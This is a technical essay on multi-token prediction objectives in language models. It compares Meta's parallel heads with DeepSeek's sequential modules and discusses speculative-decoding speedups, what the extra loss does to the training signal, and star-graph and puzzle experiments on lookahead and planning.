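After training, both designs can drop the parts that predict extra tokens. Meta's model then keeps the trunk and head 1, DeepSeek's keeps the main model, and each generates one token at a time like any other language model. Any remaining benefit must come from how the extra loss changed the parameters that are kept.

Alternatively, developers can keep the extra predictors and use them for speculative decoding. The predictors draft several tokens, and the model checks them as Stern and colleagues described. If the model samples tokens at random instead of always taking the most probable one, the check uses rejection sampling, which accepts or replaces drafted tokens at rates that leave the model's output probabilities unchanged.

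The method works because writing one token at a time leaves most of a graphics processor's capacity for parallel computation unused. *SEED* (Lin, Pynadath and Zhang, 2026) explains that each new token requires a full pass through the model, and that memory, not arithmetic, limits its speed. Checking four tokens in one pass therefore takes little longer than producing one.

Gloeckle and colleagues measured the gain with four-token models of 7 billion parameters, which continued passages they had not seen in training:

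| Heads used | Tokens per pass, code | Speed, code | Tokens per pass, Wikipedia | Speed, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00× | 1.00 | 1.00× |
| 2 | 1.94 | 1.85× | 1.88 | 1.79× |
| 3 | 2.78 | 2.54× | 2.57 | 2.35× |
| 4 | 3.50 | 3.05× | 3.12 | 2.74× |

With all four heads, the model accepted an average of 2.5 of its 3 drafted tokens on code and wrote 3.0 times as fast. Each additional head adds less than the one before, especially on Wikipedia text, where the fourth adds only about half a token per pass. This is expected because a drafted token is accepted only if all the drafted tokens before it were right, and more distant tokens are harder to predict. Zuhri and colleagues trained a small model with 16 parallel heads and found that the loss rose with each step further ahead.

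Models that read and write single bytes, which are mostly individual letters, gain even more speed. One that predicts eight bytes at once was 6.4 times as fast when it used all its heads, which makes sense because the last letters of a word are usually easy to guess.

DeepSeek reports that DeepSeek-V3 accepts its one drafted token 85% to 90% of the time, depending on the topic, and generates 1.8 times as many tokens per second as it would without drafting. That speedup is close to the maximum, because a model that drafts one token can generate at most two tokens per pass.

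Researchers count accepted tokens in different ways, so figures from different papers may not be directly comparable. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) leaves out the next token, which the model always accepts, while the table above includes it. Meta's code model scores 2.5 on the first count and 3.5 on the second.

A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that the model looks far ahead, because the rate also depends on how predictable the text is. DeepSeek's figure and the 48% that Pal and colleagues reported for GPT-J both overstate how well the model looks ahead, because the predictor already has the next token when it predicts the one after.

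The check against the main model is important. *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (Owodunni, Okocha and colleagues, 2026) omitted this check and kept every drafted byte for which the predictor's confidence was at least 90%. Independent heads reached this threshold for 58% to 65% of their bytes, compared with 46% to 52% for a single attention-based module. Yet at similar speeds the independent heads did worse on the tasks, which suggests that their high-confidence predictions were often wrong.

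Owodunni and colleagues blame the assumption that the drafted bytes are independent of each other. That may be part of the reason, but by their description the attention-based module doesn't receive the other drafted bytes either, so its better architecture could explain the result just as well.

### Drafting with a module's own guesses

Sequential modules have a teacher-forcing problem during drafting that parallel heads avoid. It doesn't affect the first drafted token, because the module can use the token that the main model has just chosen. But to draft a second token, the model has to feed the module's first guess back in, and that guess may be wrong.

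*AngelSpec* (2026) reports that the developers of the language model Hy3 had trained one module for a single step, with true tokens and clean hidden states. To draft several tokens, however, the module runs repeatedly on its own output, which it never did in training. Further training therefore runs the module for several steps on its own predictions. At each step, the module learns to match the probabilities of the main model, which stays unchanged.

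NVIDIA had a similar mismatch with Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and addressed it with less computation. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes training the shared head on hidden states drawn at random from all earlier drafting steps, so that it learns to handle input of varying quality without simulating a whole chain of drafts.

Matching the main model is slightly different from predicting text, because the check accepts a draft that agrees with what the model would have generated, even if the training text continued differently. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* compares standard multi-token training with a variant called Soft-MTP. At every size tested, Soft-MTP's extra heads come closer to the model's own next-token probabilities, and the paper reports better drafting as a result.

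### Frozen and trained trunks

Developers can add predictors to a model in two ways. They can let the extra loss update the trunk, as Meta and DeepSeek did from the start of training, or they can freeze a finished model and train only the predictors. Both methods produce a model that drafts several tokens at a time. But predictors added to a frozen model cannot change its hidden states, so they cannot make it plan more than it did before.

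A head trained on a frozen trunk is a kind of probe and has the same limits as other probes. If the trunk is trained along with the head, good drafts may also reflect information that this training added to the hidden states.

Stern and colleagues compared the two on English–German translation. A model with a single output scored 26.0 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one.

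| Tokens guessed per round | Frozen: tokens kept | Frozen: BLEU | Trained: tokens kept | Trained: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.51 | 25.8 | 1.78 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 25.8 | 2.69 | 25.1 |
| 8 | 1.76 | 25.8 | 3.01 | 24.3 |

The frozen model hardly benefited from more than four guesses. When the whole model was trained, it kept far more of them with an added layer of the same size, probably because training put more information about later words into the hidden states. But the translations also got worse, and part of the gain may have come from the model writing simpler text, which is easier to predict.

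The loss of quality isn't inevitable. Stern and colleagues also trained on translations by another model, which are more predictable than human ones. With this training data, the fully trained version with eight guesses kept 4.69 tokens per round and scored 26.1.

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, saw the same advantage in a modern language model. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that modules trained jointly with the model ended up better than modules trained while the model stayed frozen throughout.

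Training the trunk on the multi-token loss doesn't guarantee a better model. Gloeckle and colleagues took Meta's Llama 2, which had already been trained on next-token prediction, and trained it on another 200 billion tokens of code with four-token prediction. It did not become significantly better than a version that continued with next-token prediction. They suspect that the sudden change of loss disrupts an already trained model, which never fully recovers. If so, when the extra loss is introduced may matter as much as how much of the model it trains.

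The distinction also determines what one can test. Lin and colleagues compared several ways of speeding up Qwen3 models. For methods that leave the model frozen, they report only speed, because the model's answers stay the same. One of these, Apple's placeholder method by Samragh and colleagues, raised the speed of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 38 to 59 tokens per second on school mathematics problems. This speedup can't be evidence that multi-token training improves a model.

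### Who uses the objective

Multi-token prediction is now common in large models. According to *AngelSpec*, a growing number of production model families use it. Technical reports from 2026 show how some developers use it.

MiniMax followed DeepSeek closely, pretraining M2 with one module of the same design and a loss weight that fell from 0.3 to 0.1 late in training. Its stated purposes were a richer training signal and speculative decoding. To speed up drafting, MiniMax expanded to three modules near the end of pretraining and initialized them with weights copied from the main model. Randomly initialized modules had a high loss at first and temporarily made the main model worse, which shows that the extra loss affects the trunk.

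NVIDIA gives the same two purposes in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). It says the objective encourages the model to represent longer-range structure and consistently improves validation loss and benchmark scores. For drafting, earlier designs had a limit: a model with $N$ separate heads can draft at most $N$ tokens. To avoid this, NVIDIA's heads share one set of parameters during training. This produces a single head that is trained to predict at several distances and that the model can apply repeatedly.

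The successors, Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning, also use one shared head, which NVIDIA presents as built-in support for speculative decoding. DeepSeek, by contrast, wrote that the modules in DeepSeek-V3 were mainly meant to improve the main model and could also be used for speculative decoding.

A model can draft more tokens at once than it was trained to predict for most of its pretraining. DeepSeek-V3 and Hy3 learned to predict just one token beyond the next, and so did M2 for most of its pretraining. M2's three-token drafts depend on modules that MiniMax added late, while Hy3 produces longer drafts by running one module repeatedly.

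## What does the extra loss change in the training signal?

Multi-token prediction directly rewards each hidden state for containing information about tokens beyond the next one. Ordinary training also rewards this, but only when later positions use the information through attention. The size of the change depends on the design, because Meta's parallel heads have to predict a later token without the tokens in between, while DeepSeek's sequential modules receive those tokens. Neither design rewards a model for producing words that improve the rest of the text.

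### A direct route to the hidden state

In next-token training, the loss for "accountant" comes from the prediction made at "an". It can change what the model computes at "is" only through attention, and the gradient is smaller when "is" receives less attention. This can create a circular problem early in training. Training does little to increase attention to "is" until the hidden states there contain useful information, and it does little to put useful information there until attention reads from them.

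With two parallel heads, the second head at "is" also has to predict "accountant", so its error reaches the hidden state there without passing through another position. To extend the formula that Wu and colleagues use, let $\ell_j^{(m)}$ be the penalty at position $j$ for the token $m$ places ahead. The gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{m=1}^{n} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j^{(m)}$$

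In next-token training, the accountant sentence has seven terms with $i = j$, one for each next-token prediction. With two heads it has 13, six of which reward a position for predicting the token after next. Myopic training would remove the terms with $i < j$ but keep all 13. So even a myopically trained model with parallel heads should learn to store some information about later tokens, although this is inferred from the formula and not shown by experiment.

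The change is clearest at the last layer. Later positions don't use the last layer's hidden states, so in ordinary training only the next-token loss at a state's own position shapes it. In *LightMTP*, Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026) trained models whose extra predictors take these states as input. They expected later tokens to become easier to decode from the states, because the extra predictors' errors now reach the last layer directly.

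The direct route covers only a fixed number of tokens ahead. In the rhyming couplets, the line break came about eight tokens before the rhyme, so a model with four heads has no head that predicts the rhyme word from the line break. The attention route can carry a penalty back across the whole passage.

### Why some decisions count for more

Gloeckle and colleagues give two arguments, which they label as speculation, for why the extra loss improves a model. The first is about choice points, tokens that determine much of what follows, such as the answer to a question. Other decisions, such as which of two synonyms to use, don't affect the rest of the text.

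Suppose a model has three parallel heads and the training text runs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, A, B, C. The step from 5 to A is a choice point, and the model wrongly expects P, Q, R instead of A, B, C. Its predictions around the choice point are:

| Position | Correct tokens | Predicted tokens | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4, 5, A | 4, 5, P | 1 |
| 4 | 5, A, B | 5, P, Q | 2 |
| 5 | A, B, C | P, Q, R | 3 |

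The mistake causes six errors, compared with one in next-token training. If A and P were synonyms and the text continued with B and C either way, only the three predictions of A, each made from a different position, would be wrong. With $n$ heads, a mistake at a choice point causes $n(n+1)/2$ errors and an inconsequential mistake causes $n$. With four heads, that is 10 errors compared with 4, so choice points count two and a half times as much as other decisions.

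This count describes an extreme case in which the two continuations share no tokens and the model can predict each of them perfectly once it has made the choice. Most decisions in ordinary text fall somewhere between a choice point and a choice of synonyms.

The extra weight also acts indirectly on the prediction used during generation. One of the six errors belongs to head 1, which predicts P instead of A at position 5. The other five belong to heads that developers may discard after training, and these errors can improve the model's choice between A and P only by changing the trunk.

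Gloeckle and colleagues suggest how that might happen. It is sometimes easier to work out a later word first and use it to choose an earlier one. In their German example, "meiner durstenden Seele genügen", the final verb requires the dative case and so determines the form of "meiner" three words earlier. Choosing "an" because "accountant" will follow is a similar case in English. A four-token loss encourages the trunk to represent the later word in time for the layers above to use it, and they could then choose the earlier word to fit. This would be planning in the full sense, but the argument only makes it plausible that models learn to do this.

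### The second argument, in bits

Gloeckle and colleagues' second argument uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A choice between two equally likely options has an entropy of one bit. Let $X$ be the next token and $Y$ the one after it, both given the text so far. $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is what remains of it once $Y$ is known. The difference between them is the mutual information $I(X;Y)$, the amount that each token reveals about the other. Next-token prediction is concerned with

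$$H(X) = H(X \mid Y) + I(X;Y)$$

and two-token prediction with

$$H(X) + H(Y) = H(X \mid Y) + 2\,I(X;Y) + H(Y \mid X)$$

Gloeckle and colleagues set aside the last term because the model has to predict $Y$ from $X$ at the next position anyway. The remaining difference is that the mutual information counts twice, so the loss puts more weight on the part of the next token that affects what follows.

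For example, suppose "She flew to" continues equally often with "New York" and "Los Angeles", and "She has a" continues equally often with "big dog" and "large dog". If each word is one token, the quantities in bits are:

| Quantity | "New York" or "Los Angeles" | "big dog" or "large dog" |
|---|---|---|
| $H(X)$ | 1 | 1 |
| $H(Y)$ | 1 | 0 |
| $H(X \mid Y)$ | 0 | 1 |
| $H(Y \mid X)$ | 0 | 0 |
| $I(X;Y)$ | 1 | 0 |
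| Next-token loss, $H(X)$ | 1 | 1 |
| Two parallel heads, $H(X) + H(Y)$ | 2 | 1 |

Next-token training gives the choice of city and the choice of adjective equal weight, while training with two parallel heads gives the choice of city twice as much weight as the adjective.

However, training cannot lower the entropy of the text. If nothing in the passage indicates the city, the best either head can do is assign each option a probability of 0.5, and the model learns nothing from the additional bit. The doubled weight matters when the passage contains a clue that the model has not yet learned to use.

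Suppose the passage has mentioned the Statue of Liberty, which makes "New York" certain, but the model still gives "New York" a probability of only 0.5. The next-token loss then includes one avoidable bit, for "New". Training with two parallel heads adds a second avoidable bit, for "York", so learning to use the clue lowers the loss by two bits instead of one.

Ordinary mutual information can't describe this case. It is zero here, because once the city is certain, neither word reveals anything about the other. Gloeckle and colleagues therefore also derive a version for the cross-entropy loss, which compares the true distribution $p$ with the model's distribution $q$. In place of mutual information, it has a term that can be written as

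$$\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{q(x,y)}{q(x)\,q(y)}$$

The term is large when the model gives the token pairs that occur a higher probability than they would have if their tokens were independent. In the example, "New York" is the only pair that occurs, and treating its words as independent gives it a probability of 0.25. If the model as a whole gives it a probability of 0.5, the ratio is 2 and the term is 1 bit. Counting the term twice gives the two avoidable bits.

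This derivation needs a probability for each pair of tokens, but parallel heads only provide a separate probability for each token. The calculation above takes the missing pairs from ordinary generation, in which "York" always follows "New". If one multiplies the heads' probabilities instead, $q(x,y)$ equals $q(x)\,q(y)$ and the term is zero. The model still incurs two avoidable bits of loss, but in the formula they no longer come from a link between the words. The argument is therefore weaker support for the claim that the heads learn how successive tokens depend on each other than for the claim that missed clues incur a larger loss.

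### What each design requires of the trunk

At "to", the second parallel head has to give "York" and "Angeles" a probability of 0.5 each before either city's first word appears, so the model has to work out which cities are likely. It doesn't need to represent that "York" goes with "New", because the two heads make their predictions separately.

A sequential module at the same position receives "New" or "Los" as input. It could predict the second word from that input alone, even if the trunk had computed nothing useful at "to". The equations in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* show that this holds in general, because the first module receives the same text as the main model does one position later:

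| Predictor of $x_{t+2}$ | True tokens it can use | Layers that process $x_{t+1}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Main model at position $t+1$ | $x_1, \dots, x_{t+1}$ | 61 |
| Sequential module at position $t$ | $x_1, \dots, x_{t+1}$ | 1 |
| Parallel head 2 at position $t$ | $x_1, \dots, x_t$ | None |

It follows that neither of Gloeckle and colleagues' arguments applies to DeepSeek's design. In the example with the letters, a module that predicts B already has A in its input, so a wrong guess about A does not make the prediction of B wrong. With two modules and the main model, a mistake at a choice point causes three errors, the same number as a mistake about a synonym. A module adds $H(Y \mid X)$ bits to the loss instead of $H(Y)$. Since $H(Y \mid X)$ is zero for both the cities and the dogs, the two choices keep the same weight as in next-token training. This is an inference from the equations, and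 DeepSeek does not report it.

DeepSeek's loss does, however, reward the trunk for computing information that helps predict the token after next. Suppose the passage about the Statue of Liberty has reached "She flew to" and the module receives "New". The module still has to choose between "York" and "Orleans", and it has only one block of its own. The choice is much easier if the trunk has already worked out the destination. The main model could also use that information to choose "New". DeepSeek's suggestion that the objective helps a model to "pre-plan" is therefore reasonable, even though the objective never requires the model to predict a token without being given the one before it.

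Ahn, Lamb and Langford (2025) make a related objection in *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens*. They argue that neither design ensures that the hidden state at one position contains the information needed to predict several tokens. In their example, a text begins with three random bits, and a fourth random bit determines whether the next three repeat the first three exactly or repeat them with 0 and 1 swapped. At the third position, the fifth bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a parallel head can predict it as well as possible without any information about the first three.

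A sequential module receives the fourth bit, so it can work out the fifth if it also has the first. The module's block contains attention and can fetch the first bit from its original position, so the hidden state at the third position doesn't have to store it. Ahn and colleagues conclude that the extra layers bypass the bottleneck the researchers want. The objection also applies to some extent to Meta's heads, which are transformer layers and can use attention to look back.

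Ahn and colleagues tested both designs on star graphs, in which several paths leave one start node and only one reaches the goal. The model receives the connections, the start and the goal, and must write out the path. Only the step to the second node requires a choice, because every later node on the path has a single exit. A parallel head at the start has to predict later nodes without being given the second node, whereas a sequential module receives the true second node and can follow the connections from there. The module's loss therefore does little to train the model to choose the second node correctly.

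Their results fit this account. Parallel heads solved the smallest of three graph types, which had two paths of five nodes, but failed on the two larger ones. Ahn and colleagues report that DeepSeek's design solved none of them. Their own method solved all three, even though, like DeepSeek's, it supplies the true intermediate tokens. It passes them through a small attention module that can read only those tokens and one hidden state, so that hidden state has to contain everything else the prediction needs. This suggests that access to earlier positions is as much of a problem as access to the true next token. However, the paper is a short preliminary report that used small models.

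DeepSeek's design bypasses the hidden state only partly. Czinczoll and colleagues trained linear probes on the last layer of models with about 1.5 billion parameters. They found more information about later tokens after both Meta-style and DeepSeek-style training than after next-token training. Their DeepSeek-style model had three modules, whose losses together had the same weight as the main loss. The effect may well be smaller in DeepSeek-V3, which has one module with a weight of 0.3 or less.

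Guaranteeing that the hidden state contains all the relevant information would require a different loss. Researchers call a hidden state a belief state if it contains everything in the past text that helps to predict the rest. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that neither next-token nor multi-token training guarantees a belief state, because for each there is some distribution of texts for which a model's hidden state is not one. The result doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary text.

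Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, explain that attention can look up past tokens at any time, so the model doesn't have to compress them into each hidden state. They prove that a hidden state is a belief state if it gives the correct probabilities for the next token and a separate predictor can compute the next hidden state from only the current one and the next token. One could then generate the rest of the text from a single hidden state by repeatedly predicting a token and updating the state. DeepSeek's module has similar inputs, but the proof doesn't cover it because it can also look back at earlier positions and it predicts a token, not a hidden state.

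### Why the best next-token predictions stay the same

If a model had unlimited training text and capacity, and training always found the lowest possible loss, next-token training would give every possible next token its true probability. Multi-token training would do the same, because the true probabilities minimise the main predictor's loss and the extra predictors would not compete with it for capacity. In the example with the cities, "New" and "Los" would each get a probability of 0.5 under either objective. Multi-token training can therefore improve next-token predictions only when capacity or data is limited, or when training does not reach the lowest possible loss.

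Ahn and colleagues nearly make this point when they note that next-token prediction can in theory represent any distribution of texts, but that a real model may lack the capacity or gradient descent may not find the solution.

Limited capacity can also make multi-token training harmful, because a trunk that stores information about later tokens has less room for information about the next one. Czinczoll and colleagues measured next-token performance with perplexity per byte, which is roughly the number of equally likely bytes a model is choosing between. It was 1.683 after next-token training and rose to 1.712 with parallel heads and 1.762 with sequential modules, even though the multi-token models trained on 12% and 14% more text. Ahn and colleagues found a similar effect when they tried their own method on ordinary text with a 162-million-parameter model. The next-token loss rose from 3.062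 to 3.100 with one extra token and to 3.119 with four.

Limited data seems to matter too. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small models to find paths through binary trees, where the path branches at every step. Training with parallel heads worked better than next-token training in most settings, most clearly when training examples were scarce or the model was small. The next-token models improved as data and size grew, as one would expect if both objectives lead to the same solution at different speeds.

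The course of optimisation can affect what a model learns even when data is plentiful. Ahn and colleagues generated new star graphs for every batch, so their multi-token models did not fail for lack of examples. Those models were also larger than the one that succeeded, so they are unlikely to have failed for lack of parameters. Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage of parallel heads on star graphs to gradient decoupling, in which the extra head gives an early layer its own learning signal.

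Gloeckle and colleagues trained small models on children's stories and tested whether they could complete an invented two-token name that had already appeared in the story. Models with up to 30 million parameters, not counting embeddings, learned this much better with a two-token loss, but at 100 million the advantage was gone. When the training data was mostly books, which made the skill necessary earlier in training, only the two smallest models still benefited. They suggest that the extra loss helps a model learn the skill, and that next-token training is enough after that.

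### Looking ahead is different from steering

Gloeckle and colleagues believe that multi-token prediction reduces the mismatch between training and generation. It does in one respect, because the second head at "is" has to predict "accountant" without receiving "an". But as Huang and colleagues point out, next-token and multi-token prediction both use teacher forcing, so the extra loss gives the model no additional training in recovering after it writes "a" by mistake.

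An older method, scheduled sampling, gives a model practice predicting from its own output by gradually replacing true input tokens with tokens the model generated. Gloeckle and colleagues reject it for language models because mixing true and generated tokens often produces text that is ungrammatical, false or incoherent.

The targets still come from existing text, so the loss does not reward steering, which means choosing a token because of its effect on what comes next. Suppose that half of the training passages continue with "New York" and half with "Los Angeles", and that the New York passages are easier to continue. A model that steered toward the easier passages would give "New" a higher probability. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 would increase the model's average penalty for that word from 1 bit to 1.74 bits. Its later penalties would not fall in return, because half of the training passages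 would still continue with "Los Angeles". A second head doesn't change this, since it also has to predict the city in the training text.

I infer from the form of the loss that it doesn't reward steering, and a remark by Gloeckle and colleagues suggests the same. They formally define a choice point as a step where the expected future reward depends strongly on which token the model picks, but note that the definition is only an illustration, because a model trained to complete text receives no explicit reward. The definition would apply literally in reinforcement learning, where developers score text that the model has written. An early token can then earn a reward because of what it leads the model to write later.

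People who call next-token training short-sighted may therefore mean that each prediction covers only the next token, which multi-token prediction changes by extending the window. They may also mean that the training signal doesn't depend on the consequences of the model's own choices, which multi-token prediction doesn't change. Wu and colleagues' myopic training is short-sighted in a third sense, because it limits which hidden states the gradient from each loss can reach.

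A model can plan in the full sense without any reward for steering. Training rewards a model for writing "an" when it expects "accountant", because the two words go together in the training text. Neither the next-token loss nor the multi-token loss rewards steering, which means choosing "accountant" because it makes the rest of the text easier to write.

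## Does multi-token training solve tasks that need lookahead?

Multi-token training solves some small tasks on which next-token training does no better than guessing. In the clearest case, predicting one extra token raised accuracy from 50% to 100%. But tests of the same idea on slightly larger problems gave conflicting results. Several other changes to training also help, including some that keep ordinary next-token prediction. So the successes are weaker evidence about planning in ordinary text than they first appear.

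### One hard step and several easy ones

The best-known of these tasks is the star graph, which Bachmann and Nagarajan designed as a minimal test of lookahead. Suppose two paths leave node 5, one running 5, 12, 3, 9, 16 and the other 5, 7, 20, 14, 2. The model reads the eight connections in random order (3→9, 7→20, 5→12 and so on), then the start, 5, and the goal, 16. It must then write the path 5, 12, 3, 9, 16.

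The first step from 5 could go to 12 or 7, and the easiest way to choose is to work backwards from 16. Only one connection ends in 16, and it starts at 9. Looking up 9 the same way gives 3, and looking up 3 gives 12, so the first step goes to 12. A model that does these three lookups before writing 12 is planning in the full sense.

Teacher forcing makes all the other steps trivial. When the model predicts the node after 12, its input already contains the 12, so it can find the one connection that starts there, 12→3, and copy the 3 without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this reliance on the true previous node the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but actually stopped tapping when it noticed involuntary cues from its trainer.

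They expect a model to learn the shortcut early in training because it is so simple. After that, its predictions of 3, 9 and 16 are nearly perfect, and it learns nothing more from them. It has to learn the whole backward search from one target, 12, and partial progress doesn't help. A model that correctly finds 9 and 3 but gets the last lookup wrong does no better on 12 than a model that has learned nothing.

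Bachmann and Nagarajan also argue that this search can take exponential time. If a model has to combine $l$ operations and has $|C|$ candidates for each, it may have to try $|C|^l$ combinations. With ten candidates and three operations, that is 1,000 combinations. But they concede that a model inclined to repeat one operation would have only ten options to try, and the star graph needs the same lookup each time. Their argument therefore makes the failure plausible, but experiments are needed to establish it.

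### What happens in training

They trained each model on 200,000 graphs of one shape, with node labels from 0 to 99, and tested it on new graphs of the same shape. The models were a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. All three did about as well as picking a path at random, or worse on the graph with 20 paths. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-2 Large. In "First step only", the model learns to predict only the node after the start. The last two columns show results for remedies they tried.

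| Graph | Random choice | Next-token training | First step only | Teacherless training | Path written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 nodes | 50 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 paths of 20 nodes | 50 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 paths of 5 nodes | 20 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 paths of 5 nodes | 10 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 paths of 5 nodes | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

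To check that the models were using the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a randomly chosen neighbour of the start as the first step. On every graph shape except the one with 20 paths, the models followed that path to its end more than 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. Given the correct first step, a small transformer nearly always finished the path, even when it was 40 nodes long, so accumulated errors weren't the problem.

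The shortcut lets a model predict the later nodes without learning how to find the first, which those targets might otherwise have taught it. It doesn't seem to trap the model in a bad solution, because the "first step only" models still failed even though they had no later nodes to predict and so no shortcut to learn.

### Training without the true tokens

Bachmann and Nagarajan's main remedy is teacherless training, a method that other researchers had proposed for faster generation. It replaces the true path in the model's input with copies of a meaningless dummy token $m$. The targets stay the same, so with prompt $p$ and path $r_1, r_2, \dots$ the loss is

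$$L = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(r_i \mid p, m, \dots, m)$$

The model must now predict 12, 3, 9 and 16 from only the graph, the start and the goal. It also uses dummy tokens when it generates, so it has to compute the whole path without being given any of it.

Teacherless training raised GPT-2 Large's accuracy from chance to nearly perfect on three of the five shapes in the table, with 98.8% on two paths of ten nodes. It failed completely on the other two shapes. The objective was often so hard that the models couldn't fit even their training examples. The small transformer, trained from scratch, solved only the smallest graph, and Mamba solved none. So removing the shortcut can make the first step learnable, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will learn it.

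Where teacherless training worked, the model showed signs of having learned to search backwards. On graphs with five paths of five nodes, accuracy rose earliest for the nodes nearest the goal, as one would expect if the model first learned to find 9, which takes one lookup, then 3, which takes two, and finally 12.

The last column of the table shows that the lookups are easy. When the model writes the path from the goal to the start, each lookup becomes a written step, and the model learns the task almost perfectly with ordinary next-token training. The hard part is learning to do several lookups before writing anything.

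Like teacherless training, Meta's parallel heads predict later tokens without receiving the ones in between, so the shortcut doesn't work for those predictions. But Meta's method also keeps the ordinary next-token loss, and the first head can still use the shortcut.

### When one extra token is enough

Huang and colleagues tested whether that is enough. They trained transformers with parallel heads, then used only the first head to write the path, one node at a time. On graphs with two paths of five nodes, models trained only to predict the next token stayed at 50% accuracy regardless of the number of examples. A model with 16 million parameters that was also trained to predict one extra token reached 100% with 500,000 examples.

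It may seem surprising that one more token is enough when the goal is four steps away. Counting lookups suggests an explanation. With a second head, training on the example graph includes these three predictions:

| Node to predict | Predicted from | Lookups back from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Second head at 12 | 1 |
| 3 | Second head at 5 | 2 |
| 12 | First head at 5 | 3 |

The model thus gets one-step and two-step versions of the search along with the three-step version it needs. (It could also find 9 by following two connections forward from 12, but it can't get from 5 to 3 that way without choosing a path.) In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) gives a similar explanation for the benefit of multi-token losses. The model must predict each extra target without the true node that would have made the prediction trivial, so it has to follow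 several connections at once, and the shorter searches help it learn the longer ones. Huang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified two-layer model, that the extra head leads training to a backward search.

A model could get a perfect score on such a small graph without finding paths. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that it could instead memorise the answer's position in the list for each order of the connections. Eight connections have 40,320 possible orders, so 500,000 examples would cover each order about 12 times.

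Huang and colleagues' results on a larger graph make this explanation unlikely. A graph with five paths of five nodes has 20 connections, which can be listed in more than $10^{18}$ orders. A model with 25 million parameters, trained to predict three tokens on a million of these graphs, still got every test graph right. The next-token version got 97% of its training graphs right but only 20% of new ones, no better than guessing.

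They also asked whether the extra head helps only by counteracting the shortcut. Their binary trees don't offer a shortcut, because the true previous node doesn't determine the next. Next-token training learned that task but usually did worse than training with the extra head, so the extra loss has some benefit even without a shortcut.

However, another difference between the tree and the star graph could explain why next-token training succeeds. Near the end of the tree's path, the model has to make choices it can work out with only one or two lookups from the goal. Like the second head on a star graph, these choices could teach it the longer search. Huang and colleagues caution that a large next-token model trained on 500,000 examples might have memorised all possible problems of this size, so they put more weight on the comparisons with less data or smaller models.

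### Number puzzles and logic problems

Huang and colleagues then tried two tasks that weren't designed around the shortcut. In Countdown, a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 19 from 11, 14, 40 and 97 by computing (97 − 40) / (14 − 11). In 3-SAT, it has to assign true or false to a set of variables so that they satisfy every clause of a formula. Each clause lists three conditions, such as "A is true" or "B is false", and at least one must hold. Their formulas had seven variables and 45 clauses. The percentages of problems solved were:

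| Tokens predicted | Countdown | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (next-token) | 60.27 | 10.40 |
| 2 | 60.36 | 28.17 |
| 3 | 63.20 | 69.50 |
| 4 | 62.09 | 63.10 |
| 5 | 62.75 | 82.83 |
| 6 | 63.17 | 82.00 |
| 7 | 64.93 | 87.47 |

The gain on Countdown is small. Predicting one extra token added 0.09 percentage points, and predicting seven tokens added less than five. Accuracy fell by more than a point between three and four tokens, so much of the variation may be noise. Huang and colleagues also report each model's best accuracy during training, not its final accuracy. If Countdown requires as much planning as they suggest, the extra loss either produced little planning or produced planning that seldom led to the right answer.

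The gain on 3-SAT is much larger, but it came from a model with 5.3 million parameters and only 50,000 training examples, which favours an objective with more training signal per example. The task is still informative because, assuming the formulas treat all variables alike, later variables aren't inherently easier than earlier ones, so a backward search like the one on star graphs can't explain the gain.

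A simpler explanation would be that multi-token training gives the model more hard targets. If the model writes the values in order, teacher forcing gives it the first six before it predicts the seventh, which it can then find by checking the clauses. Only the earliest values train it to solve the formula. With seven heads, it may have to predict all seven values from the formula alone. That would be a benefit of the extra loss, and it would make the model compute later values before writing the first. But we can't tell from the accuracies whether the model uses those later values to choose the first one.

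### Joint prediction and the return of the shortcut

On the example graph, a DeepSeek-style module that must predict 3 gets the true 12 as input and can look up 12→3, just as in next-token training. This would explain why the design failed in Ahn and colleagues' comparison, although their own method, joint prediction, also receives the true tokens and succeeded.

Let $h_t$ be the last hidden state of the main model at position $t$. Joint prediction adds a loss for $D$ further tokens to the ordinary loss $L_1$:

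$$L = L_1 - \frac{\lambda}{D} \sum_t \sum_{i=1}^{D} \log P_\theta(x_{t+1+i} \mid h_t, x_{t+1}, \dots, x_{t+i})$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the further tokens count. A small module predicts them by adding a scaled copy of $h_t$ to the embedding of each true token, running a single attention layer over the resulting vectors, and adding $h_t$ to the output. The module can't attend to the prompt.

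This restriction probably keeps the shortcut from returning. To get from 12 to 3, the module needs the connection 12→3, but it can't access the list of connections in the prompt. The hidden state at 5 could store both paths, or the model could already have found the right path and store only that one, which takes half as much information here and a fifth as much with five paths. If the restriction does prevent the shortcut, the true tokens do little harm unless they are combined with access to the prompt. Ahn and colleagues did not test this by giving their module access to the prompt and changing nothing else.

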